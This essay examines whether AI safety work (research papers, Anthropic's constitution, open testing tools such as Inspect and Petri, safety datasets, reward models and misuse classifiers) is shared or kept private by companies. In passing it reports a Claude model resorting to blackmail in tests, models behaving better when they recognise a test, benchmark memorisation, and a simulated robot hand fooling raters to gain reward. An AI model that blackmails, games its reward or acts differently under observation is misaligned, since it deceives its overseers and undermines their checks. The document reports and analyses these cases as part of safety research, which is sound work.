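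Companies may also hold back results that make them look bad. Researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had withheld work showing Google's models performing worse than others, as Sherwood News reports in *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. DeepMind had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which might have been to avoid a public quarrel, since those results would not have embarrassed Google.

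Strauss and colleagues think legal risk adds to the problem, because a company's records of how its product behaves could help someone suing it. They found 53 university papers on misinformation and spam but eight from the companies, a much wider gap than in generative AI research as a whole. The gap would also appear if the companies were less interested in the subject.

Publishing alignment research can embarrass the company that does it. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which its model Claude resorted to blackmail, and the newspaper coverage reflected badly on the company. Other developers' models may have behaved just as badly without outsiders knowing. Everyone who reads such results can learn from them, but only the company that publishes them is embarrassed, which weakens the incentive to publish, as with other public goods.

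Some results could help people do harm. Delaney and colleagues point out that attackers can learn what to try next from research on resisting attacks, whereas interpretability research is fairly safe to publish. A company worried about this has to keep the result from the public but has no reason to keep it from a rival that needs the same defence.

The hardest cases are safety results that would also make AI more capable. Delaney and colleagues see no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research. For example, Christiano and colleagues developed RLHF for safety, and it then helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use. Publishing a result like that could speed up every developer, including the careless ones, and leave the world less safe.

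A company might let an outside evaluator study its internal data, then remove the most informative evidence from the published report because that evidence could speed up other developers. This is a safety reason, but those developers are also the company's competitors, so a company that cared only about market share would remove the same evidence.

How the company treats people who are not competitors is a better clue to its motive, but not a decisive one. It might show the evaluator the full evidence because it is concerned about acceleration, or because it wants an outside endorsement while keeping its commercial secrets.

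Lack of time is probably the most common reason that results go unpublished. It is a less likely reason for the most valuable results, because a company will find time to write up a result it badly wants people to see. When an important safety method stays private, the company is more likely to be protecting a commercial advantage or to fear helping others build more capable AI, and outsiders often cannot tell which.

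### A constitution that anyone can read

On 22 January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its general-access Claude models, which it also uses to train them. The company explains in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that the document replaces a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. The text is a public good, since any rival can read it, borrow from it or train on it.

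A rival that wants a model to behave like Claude needs more than the text. In the 2022 method, the model used the principles one at a time to criticise and compare answers, and this procedure was published. But a document full of reasons can be used in training in many ways, so the rival has to decide what training examples to make from it, how many to use, at what stage, and in what proportion to the other training data.

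In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic published experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Claude's constitution also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on that test but not on separate audits of its behaviour.

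That last result may be the most useful to a competitor. A company that trained on cases resembling its own test would see its score rise and might conclude that it had solved the problem. Studying or distilling Claude would not reveal the mistake, because a finished model contains no record of the methods its developer tried and dropped. Failed approaches are easy to keep secret, and rivals can learn of them almost only through papers.

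A competitor who learns from the findings that stories help must still write or generate good ones and find out how many its own model needs. The experiments used older models, so the best mixture for a current one may differ, and Anthropic can keep refining its own version in private. The constitution and the findings have a *t* close to 1, because rivals had them on the day they came out. However, *v*, the fraction of their value that a rival can copy, is uncertain. It is high if most of the benefit comes from knowing which kinds of training to use, and low if most of it comes from the training examples and the details of the mixture. A rival could find out by training one of its own models on the published constitution and running the same audits.

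## Open tools, datasets and test sets

A rival that wanted to run such audits would not have to write its own software, because Anthropic and the British government both give away programs for testing AI models. Like a published method, a program works just as well after thousands of people have copied it. But someone has to maintain it, and some tests lose their value once the questions are public.

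### Free code and scarce maintainers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released the toolkit Inspect in May 2024. A test built with it has three parts, according to the tool's documentation, UK AISI's *Inspect*. The dataset holds questions and their correct answers. In one sample question, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to a pantry, and the model must say where she will look for it. The solver gives the model the question and can also tell it to reason step by step or criticise its first answer. The scorer compares the final answer with the correct one.

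Inspect has an MIT licence, according to the Ecosyste.ms catalogue entry *Inspect*, so anyone may use, change or sell the code if they keep the copyright notice. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* lists more than 240 contributors to Inspect, and the tool's users include other governments and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that uses one AI model, the auditor, to test another. The auditor acts out a scenario with the model under test, and a third model, the judge, scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or helping with harmful requests. The first run covered 14 models and started from 111 seed instructions, each describing a situation for the auditor to create.

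Anthropic built Petri on the UK government's Inspect code, and both the government and OpenAI, a competitor, benefited from the result. UK AISI lists Petri among the extensions that other organisations have built for Inspect, and made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that Anthropic also used Petri in a collaboration with OpenAI.

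In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that other companies would regard Petri's results as neutral. Competitors could already run the code for free, but a test is less useful to a company if customers suspect a rival designed it to favour its own models. Giving up control therefore probably made Petri more useful to competitors.

Free tools can lead organisations to spend less on building their own. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, dropped its own testing software after trying Inspect for three months. This is free-riding, but it does little harm if every organisation would otherwise write the same program. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, Apollo gives avoiding duplicated effort as a reason for the switch and says it aims to contribute improvements. It also lists the risk that outside maintainers may not have time for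 the features it needs most.

Maintainers' time is rival, so an engineer who spends an afternoon fixing a bug for Apollo cannot spend it on a bug for METR. Inspect Evals, a separate library of ready-made tests that run on Inspect, shows how scarce this time can become. The London organisation Arcadia Impact managed the library under a contract with UK AISI, while METR, the research organisation RAND and the US government's AI testing centre used it for free.

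In late 2025 Arcadia Impact sought funding for the equivalent of three full-time staff and got enough for 1.2. It expected to have at most two-thirds of the engineering hours it needed to answer most bug reports and code contributions within a few days. Some users didn't trust the tests and each checked them separately, which wasted much of the effort that a shared library should save. Donors gave the $50,000 that Arcadia Impact requested to cover the gap. One donor, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, contributed $10,000 of grant money and said a large funder should provide hundreds of thousands or millions.

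Checking a test takes money as well as time. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025), written by three of the library's managers, explains that contributors run each new test on a leading model and look for a score within 5% of the published one. Larger differences are fairly common because researchers often leave out the exact settings they used. To save money, contributors often run only 10–20% of the questions or stop at $100, so they may miss rare but important cases.

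By May 2026 the Inspect Evals library had more than 120 tests, and its *About the Register* announced that maintaining them all in one package was "not sustainable". Anyone with a new test would have to host it themselves, and Inspect Evals would only list it. By November, the nonprofit that now maintains the library accepted code changes only from contributors it had approved in advance, according to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026).

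Anyone can still copy the whole library. The maintainers have restricted only who can send them code to review. Their reviewing time was a common-pool good when any stranger could send them code.

### Data about what goes wrong

Data can reveal more about a company than a testing tool can. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* mainly proposes a public data trust, a national body that would manage AI training data on the public's behalf and charge commercial developers to use it. The proposal makes an exception for "safety-enhancing" data, such as people's judgements about which of two answers is less harmful, which are expensive to collect. A developer that takes the time to collect them may lose customers to one that doesn't. To counter free-riding, the trust would pay for such data and publish them for anyone to use. Outsiders could then also look for faults in the data.

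A company that collects safety data can refuse to give a copy to rivals who want to train their own models or safety classifiers on them. Anthropic published a large set of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers in 2022, but it could have kept the files private. Unreleased safety data are a club good, meaning that many companies could use the same data without depleting them, but the owner can exclude others. The case for public funding therefore depends less on companies being unable to keep such data private than on the waste when each of them pays to collect similar data.

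Self-driving car companies keep their safety data private, and Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *My Precious Crash Data*. In 2023 they interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations for 50 to 90 minutes each, all of whom worked with records of crashes and near-crashes. Six were at traditional carmakers or suppliers and six at organisations specialising in self-driving technology. Three of the twelve had academic ties.

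The interviewees all saw benefits in sharing. One complained that self-driving cars in the San Francisco Bay Area keep collecting the same data on the same streets. They also thought companies could overcome the obstacles that earlier research had emphasised. Most companies already blur the faces of people on the street, for example, and they have ways to reduce the cost of handling huge files. Sandhaus and colleagues conclude that companies have the tools to share crash data but lack a reason to.

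One barrier to sharing crash data, according to the study, is that the data reveal how a company works. The events a company chooses to record show what it considers dangerous. One interviewee's team looked for a person lying on the ground, because that often meant a car had hit a cyclist or motorcyclist. The format and labels give clues about the company's sensors and software, including unreleased prototypes. The recorded failures show where its cars still go wrong and raise questions about who is legally responsible. The data also take a lot of work to assemble, and one company employed 600 to 700 people to label data. Even sharing between teams in the same company can be contentious.

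The other barrier is that the interviewees saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. They agreed that road safety is a public good but thought the work they put into the data made it private property. "The data is the new gold," one said, because the first company to solve a problem is the first to market. None of them reported using another organisation's crash data to design their cars, so the spillover share of crash data was probably close to zero.

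Sandhaus and colleagues suggest ways to share the lessons without the recordings. Companies could contribute dangerous situations to a shared simulator, where every company's software would have to handle them. They could also train a common model, each improving it on its own data and sharing only the model. Universities could act as go-betweens, and regulators could separate the facts companies must share from the design knowledge they may keep private.

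The study is small, and its interviewees, whom Sandhaus and colleagues found through personal contacts, all had a Western view of the industry. People who agree to discuss confidential work are probably more open than their colleagues, so the industry may be even more reluctant to share than it appears from the interviews.

AI companies face much the same two barriers. Conversations in which a chatbot gave dangerous help show what the company counts as dangerous and which tricks still work, and they could help someone suing the company. Labelling them is also expensive. A rival could probably make more use of these conversations than a carmaker could of another's crash recordings, which depend on the position and type of the sensors, because a message that gets past one chatbot's defences will often work on another with few changes. This makes sharing more valuable for safety but riskier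 for the company. As a compromise, companies can exchange warnings about attacks within a small group.

Privacy is a more serious obstacle for AI companies than for carmakers. A carmaker can blur a face without losing what matters about the crash, but a conversation can identify the person who wrote it even after the company removes the name. But AI companies can generate artificial conversations, as Petri does, and share them without exposing any customer. The comparison with cars therefore applies well to records of real customers and attacks but poorly to artificial data, which AI companies have been much more willing to release.

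### Test sets that wear out

A test can be run repeatedly, but its results become less reliable once a developer trains a model on the questions, often by accident. People discuss public tests online and post solutions, and developers collect those pages with other web data for training. A later model may then get a question right because it remembers the answer. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* points out that outsiders usually can't check for this because developers keep their training data private.

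In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam found signs that models had memorized parts of SWE-bench Verified, a public coding test made from real bug reports in open-source projects. They showed models a bug report without any of the project's code and asked which file contained the bug. Models named the right file up to 76% of the time for bugs from the test, but at most 53% of the time for bugs from projects that SWE-bench doesn't cover. Memorization of the test could explain the gap, but so could SWE-bench's use of popular projects, whose code the models may know well anyway.

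A public test set therefore behaves like a common-pool good. Nobody can keep developers away from the questions, and each model trained on them makes the test less useful to everyone who relies on its scores. A developer that has avoided the questions can still learn something from testing its own model, but a customer or regulator comparing two companies' scores can't tell which company avoided them. Unlike a fishing boat, which keeps its catch, a developer that trains on a test by accident loses a way to measure its own model. If it is a safety test, the developer may also overestimate the model's safety, as experiments by Kutasov and colleagues suggest.

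Safety tests can also fail because a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual, so Petri's designers have tried to make its scenarios more realistic. Dish, an add-on released with version 3.0, runs tests with the standing instructions and surrounding software that a company uses in its real product. An outside tester without those materials can't make the test as realistic, even though the testing code is free.

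The simplest way to protect a test is to keep its questions secret. But when a tester puts secret questions to a closed model, the questions normally pass through the developer's servers. The tester has to trust the developer not to keep them, or the developer has to trust someone else with the model. Abbas and colleagues report that there is no standard way to give people access to private tests without this risk. Each owner sets different restrictions, and Inspect Evals has had difficulty getting any results on private tests. Abbas and colleagues propose one trusted system for the whole field. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* proposes that the public data trust hold important tests, including those for truthfulness and power-seeking, and keep all test questions out of the training data it supplies.

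Controlled access turns the test into a club good. All approved members can use it without making it less useful to the others, as long as none of them leaks the questions. As with Buchanan's swimming pool, the club can have too many members, because each one adds to the risk of a leak. If each member has an independent 2% chance of leaking the questions in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 18% for a club of ten and about 64% for a club of fifty.

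Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Users of Inspect Evals complained about faults in the datasets behind some tests, and Arcadia Impact gave SWE-bench as a recent example. Users of a secret test can't look for such faults themselves and have to rely on its owner to find them.

A test's owner can instead replace the questions regularly. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios three months after the tool's launch, along with measures to make tests harder for models to recognise. Petri's scenarios should stay useful for longer than fixed questions, because the auditor creates a new conversation each time. The new questions are a club good until their owner publishes them, and the old ones can stay public so that anyone can check how the test works. But someone has to keep paying for new questions, and Inspect Evals had trouble finding money just to maintain old ones.

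Some researchers worry about publishing anything about alignment tests, because future models may train on the descriptions and learn to recognise a test or imitate the misbehaving AI in an example. Anthropic described a case in its May 2025 report on the Claude 4 models. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes brought up details from fictional scenarios that Anthropic had invented for an earlier experiment on deceptive behaviour. Anthropic had published transcripts of that experiment, and they had ended up in the model's training data.

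The usual reply is that one text among trillions of words has almost no effect on a model, but this argument is weaker when many authors rely on it, because their articles together can have an effect even if no single article does. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* similarly says that an individual gains little bargaining power by withholding data, since a few examples hardly change a model. It also cites research in which altering 0.01% of a set of captioned images made a model give a chosen caption to a chosen picture. That was a deliberate attack, and an ordinary essay about alignment is unlikely to have such a precise effect.

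The reply is convincing for a single paper or blog post, which may help many researchers and is a tiny part of what a model reads, but much less so for a large collection of transcripts like the one that affected Claude. A company can publish the paper and give the full transcripts only to researchers who agree not to repost them, which makes the findings a public good and the transcripts a club good.

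## Trained reward models and safety classifiers

Companies collect judgements about a model's answers mainly to train other models, including reward models and safety classifiers. Each of these is a file of weights that never has to leave the company's computers, so it is far easier to keep private than a paper or a testing tool.

### How companies make and use them

A reward model learns from choices between pairs of answers, as in RLHF and constitutional AI. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the usual way to turn these choices into a scorer. The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*, and the scores of answers A and B determine the predicted probability that a judge prefers A:

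*P*(A preferred to B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

If the scores are equal, the probability that a judge prefers A is 50%. If A is one point ahead, it is about 73%, and if A is three points ahead, it is about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights until the scores make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible.

When the developer trains the main model against this reward model, a penalty keeps the main model from moving too far from its starting point, because a model trained hard enough for a high score will find answers that score well without being good. The developer can also use the reward model without training the main model further, by having the main model write, say, 16 answers to a question and keeping the one that scores highest.

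Safety classifiers also start from human judgements. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which staff gather thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content and label them according to a written policy. The classifier learns the policy only through these labels, so it has to be retrained when the policy changes.

The finished file is non-rival, meaning a copy works equally well for every holder, but each holder needs its own computing power to use it, which can cost much more than making the file did. Malik and colleagues report that training a reward model with 8 billion weights took 64 GPU-hours for each pass through the data (a GPU is the kind of chip that trains and runs AI models). Training a main model of the same size against it took 16 GPUs two days, or 768 GPU-hours. A competitor that obtained the reward model for free would save the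 cost of training it and collecting the human judgements, but would still have to pay for the 768 GPU-hours.

A reward model is especially easy to withhold because nobody outside the company needs to use it. Customers may notice when a classifier blocks a message, but a rival can distil much less from this than from a chatbot's full answers. Some companies reveal more. OpenAI's Moderation API, for example, lets other developers run the classifier on their content, while OpenAI keeps the weights. Reward models and classifiers are club goods when a company keeps them to itself or shares them on its own terms.

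### A classifier with a private and an open version

OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner, receives the text of a policy along with the content to check, so it doesn't have to infer the policy from examples. It reasons about how the policy applies and gives a verdict. OpenAI trained it by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. Staff can change what it blocks by editing the policy, which is faster than retraining a classifier. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

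This reasoning takes a lot of computing power. To limit its use, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers to find content in sensitive areas such as biology and self-harm, and sends only that content to Safety Reasoner. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches.

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight implementation of the same approach, in two sizes (120b and 20b). The licence lets anyone use, modify and deploy the models. OpenAI worked on the release with ROOST, a nonprofit that promotes open-source tools for online safety.

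OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the open and private versions. In its internal test, a model applied several policies to the same text, and OpenAI counted the result as correct only if the model judged every policy correctly. This is why all the scores are low. A classifier that was right 85% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would get all five right only about 44% of the time. ToxicChat, a public test made from users' messages to a chatbot, uses an F1 score, which falls when a classifier misses harmful content or flags harmless content.

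| Model | Who can hold the weights | Multi-policy accuracy | ToxicChat F1 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety Reasoner | OpenAI only | 52.2% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Anyone | 46.3% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Anyone | 43.6% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking, a general model | OpenAI only | 43.2% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, a general model | Anyone | 32.5% | 76.7% |

OpenAI made the larger open classifier by fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b, which anyone could already download. A rival using gpt-oss-120b would gain 13.8 points on the internal test by switching to the new classifier, and 19.7 by switching to the private Safety Reasoner. By this measure, the release made about 70% of the improvement public. This figure is only a rough guide to *v*, the fraction of the safety value that a rival can copy, because accuracy on OpenAI's own policies may matter little to a company with different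 ones. On another public test, from 2022, the open and private versions scored almost the same.

ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* slightly overstates the release by describing it as opening up a core component of OpenAI's safety system, a model already in use in important products. Safety Reasoner itself stayed private and did better on the internal test than the released model. ROOST also calls the release a permanent shared resource that nobody can withdraw. That is true of the files, but OpenAI can keep improving Safety Reasoner without releasing the improvements.

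OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than the open models, particularly on complex risks, and that the open models can be too slow and expensive to check everything on a large platform. OpenAI deals with the speed and expense by using small classifiers that it did not release, so a rival would have to build or find its own.

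These costs reduce the spillover share. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier like Safety Reasoner would be worth $10 million to a rival over its useful life. The rival downloads the open version for free on the first day and gets 70% of the value, but spends $4 million on computing power to run it. Then *v* is 0.7, *t* is 1 and *c* is 0.4, so *s* is 0.3.

OpenAI also benefits from the release. It says it wants feedback from researchers, and ROOST set up a forum where users of open safety models compare results. If outsiders find a weakness in the open version, OpenAI can check the private one for it.

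### A nuclear classifier made with the US government

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It developed the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, and with US national laboratories.

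NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude models for dangerous knowledge in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, written to avoid revealing more highly classified information. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To test it without showing customers' conversations to the government, the company generated artificial prompts, some worrying and some harmless. The NNSA checked whether the classifier labeled them correctly, Anthropic refined the classifier, and they repeated the process.

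The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its verdicts were correct. These figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts, so only about 80 may have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless conversations would have about a one-in-five chance of flagging none of 80. In real use, where almost every conversation is harmless, that error rate would produce far more false alarms than genuine ones.

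The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a portion of Claude's real traffic, such as flagging conversations about news from the Middle East. A further review of several flagged conversations together showed that these were harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic judged that it worked well in practice but gave no detection rate for real traffic. That rate would be hard to measure because nobody knows how many harmful conversations a classifier has missed.

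Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool. But a developer that receives only the approach, and not the trained classifier, still needs the list of warning signs, engineers to build a classifier from it, and NNSA staff to check the results. Time those staff spend helping one developer is not available to another, and the agency decides who gets it and who sees the list. The agency can therefore exclude a developer from part of this work even if Anthropic is willing to share everything it has.

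### When a borrowed reward model fits badly

A company doesn't have to make its own reward model, because anyone can download a good one. When Malik and colleagues published the RewardBench 2 test in 2025, the model with the highest score was an open one, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which the Chinese company Skywork had trained on 26 million pairs of answers. Most questions in the test have four answers, only one of them correct, so guessing would score 25%. Skywork's model averaged 84.1%, with 96.7% on safety questions and 66.3% on questions about following precise instructions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, two closed general models used as judges, averaged 79.5% and 76.5%.

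Developers rely on such files. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a language model whose developers used another open reward model from the same Skywork series instead of making one or paying for new human labels. They also paid nothing for the training prompts, which they took from the data on helpful and harmless answers that Anthropic published in 2022.

However, a high score doesn't guarantee that a reward model will help a particular main model. Malik and colleagues trained copies of Tulu 3 8B SFT against 17 reward models. Before this training, Tulu 3 8B SFT averaged 54.1 on nine tests of general ability. The table compares the results for nine reward models made from Tulu models with those for three made from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its last column gives the average on a different set of tests, in which the reward models were used only to choose among 16 answers.

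| What the reward model was made from | RewardBench 2 score | Main model's average after training | Average when choosing among answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu models | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models had the best benchmark scores and were the best at choosing answers, but they were poor at training the Tulu model. It gained at most 2.3 points from them, compared with at least 5.4 from the Tulu-based ones. Malik and colleagues also deliberately made some reward models bad by training them on reversed preferences. The best of these raised the Tulu model's score to 56.4, as high as the best Llama-based one.

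The mismatch in this experiment was small, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were trained from the same base model. Malik and colleagues left out reward models that split text into tokens differently from Tulu, because using them in training is complicated. A rival using a reward model from an unrelated family would face the same complication.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) offers a mathematical reason why the same reward model can help one model and not another. Training makes better-scoring answers more likely, so it needs differences between the scores of answers the model is already likely to give. Razin, Wang and colleagues measure these differences by the variance of the scores. They prove that, if other conditions stay the same, the time needed to improve a model by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3.

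Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, which a reward model scores at 0.1 and 0.9. The variance of the scores is 0.16. If a second model is equally likely to give answers scored at 0.88 and 0.90, the variance is 0.0001. The second model's minimum training time is about 12 times as long, even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly.

Razin and colleagues also tested four public reward models on several small language models. The reward model that produced the most improvement varied by language model and wasn't always the most accurate. They measured improvement with a separate reward model rather than with people, so the experiment supports the theory but does not show how users would rate the results.

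How well a reward model fits the model it scores seems to matter less when a developer uses it only to choose among answers. *MASPRM* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on the outputs of a model from Alibaba's Qwen family also helped to guide a Llama model's search for answers. Accuracy rose by 8.7 to 13.0 points over a search without a learned reward model. A rival can therefore get more from a poorly fitting reward model by generating several answers to every question and using it to choose among them, but this takes more computing power for as long as the product runs.

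A rival can also use a reward model more easily if its own model comes from the same open family. *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) describes training a small Qwen3 model against an open reward model that NVIDIA made from a larger Qwen3 model. With a standard training method, the small model's score on a ten-point conversation test rose from 4.66 to 6.35. The training rewarded helpfulness, so this result shows that the reward model was useful but not that it made the small model safer.

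Borrowers may also take on values they did not choose. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) includes an analysis of ten open reward models, all built from Meta's Llama 3 or Google's Gemma 2 models. If a reward model keeps some of its base model's biases, as the title indicates, a rival that trains against it may pass those biases on to its own model.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe for a good reward model rather than its weights. This suits a large company with its own family of models, which has the resources to follow the recipe but may find that no open reward model fits its models. Such a company could gain more from a paper explaining how a competitor trained its reward model than from the model itself. A small developer that builds on Llama or Qwen is in the opposite position and gains most from the weights.

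### What a good filter is worth to its owner

A better classifier can let a company start selling a new model sooner. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Amodei cited the pause as an example of the "costly delays" Anthropic had accepted.

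A company has a strong commercial motive to keep a classifier private if it needs that classifier to release a new model. If the model would bring in a hypothetical extra $50 million a month, a classifier that allowed its release three months sooner would be worth $150 million to the company. A rival also waiting for a classifier might gain as much from a copy, and could then launch at the same time.

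A company can publish its method while keeping its best classifier private, and rivals that read the paper will need time to build their own. The company can still take part in the "Race to the Top" that Amodei (2026) describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which other companies adopt safety innovations once someone has published them. Release can also help people who want to evade a filter. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives the risk of helping attackers and the need to protect company secrets as reasons for leaving details out of the public version.

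A classifier is worth this much only to a company that would otherwise hold back its model. A rival willing to release its model with weak filters doesn't lose sales by waiting for better ones. Unless the law or its customers demand stronger protection, it may not run a good classifier even if someone gives it the file, because the computing power would still cost money.

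## Know-how held by research teams

A rival that wants a good classifier and has read how to make one still needs people who can get the method to work. Much of what those people know isn't in any paper. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can recognise a friend's face or ride a bicycle, for example, but can't explain how. Tacit know-how also includes things that people could write down but haven't, such as a setting that a researcher changed on a hunch just before an experiment worked.

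### What the papers left out

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. The laser was fairly cheap, and someone who had built one before could make the simplest version in a few days. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how the skill spread from North America to seven British laboratories. Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried.

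Some of the gaps in the papers were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But the builders often didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed precise machining, which one group tried and couldn't do. Two other groups built working lasers, one with electrodes filed roughly to shape and the other with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

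In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes a similar problem with building a laser. Someone working only from the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which would make the lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. A visitor to a working laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode.

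The laboratories that succeeded had learned through visits, telephone calls or people who came to work for a while, and always from someone who had built a working laser. Two attempts to learn from people who had all the details but had never built one failed. Collins chose a new, experimental field because tacit knowledge would be easy to see there, so the study can't show how much such knowledge matters elsewhere. Tacit knowledge can matter for a long time, though. Western scientists first repeated some Russian measurements of sapphire in 1999, about 20 years after the originals, and Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least part of the delay to missing know-how.

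*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that even nuclear weapons depend on unwritten know-how. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the United States was about to test. MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* recounts that the Soviet team set out to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Producing plutonium in a country wrecked by war accounts for some of that time. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several British scientists had worked on the American project.

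The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines but relied on experience to decide which results to trust. One tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design but couldn't, because the subject was "too dynamic". Interviewees said a new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Some of this testimony came from people campaigning against a ban on nuclear tests, who had a reason to stress how much they learned from testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that a newcomer gains a good deal from knowing that the task is possible, and can bring skills from neighbouring fields.

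### Judgement in alignment work

Alignment researchers need similar judgement to notice when a model is exploiting its reward. When OpenAI and DeepMind tested RLHF in 2017, they tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the people rating the videos thought it had succeeded. The ratings alone did not reveal the problem. OpenAI published the example, so its rivals know about that trick, but a researcher who has seen dozens of others may suspect a new one sooner.

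Choosing training data also takes judgement. Kutasov and colleagues trained on stories about AIs behaving well. A company that does the same needs someone who can read a batch of the stories and notice flaws, such as an AI that behaves well only when people are watching.

Judging whether a test result is real also takes know-how. When a score falls outside the 5% margin that Inspect Evals allows, a researcher can't tell from the rule alone whether the cause is a missing setting, a faulty question or a real difference between models. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told newcomers in 2025 that research judgement comes largely from feedback, which arrives slowly, and that a good mentor can speed this up.

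Know-how is probably a lower barrier to copying work in alignment than it was in weapons design. A program runs the same way on another company's computers, whereas even a careful copy of a laser might not work. Weapons designers also had few tests to learn from, while an alignment researcher can run several small experiments in a day. DeepSeek adopted constitutional AI after Anthropic published it. The barrier is probably highest for work on the largest models, where each experiment is expensive and few people have had any practice.

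### Private hours and shared skill

A researcher's working hours are a private good because they are rival, like the time of Inspect's maintainers, and because an employer can refuse to lend its staff. One of the TEA laser's inventors told Collins that requests for lectures and conference appearances had halted the development programme for a full year.

Researchers can teach colleagues what they know without becoming less skilled themselves. Skill is rival in Romer's sense, which limits how much work one person can do but doesn't stop the knowledge from spreading to other people. A team's know-how is therefore closest to a club good, though it is unusually hard to keep exclusive and takes many hours to copy. The company can keep it from competitors only while the people who have it stay and keep quiet.

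Whether researchers stay with their employer depends partly on the law. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, and California has refused since 1872 to enforce most non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to leave for a competitor. In 2024, the state extended the rule to contracts signed in other states. Courts in some other states may also keep people out of a new job because they would inevitably use their old employer's secrets there, but California's courts reject that argument.

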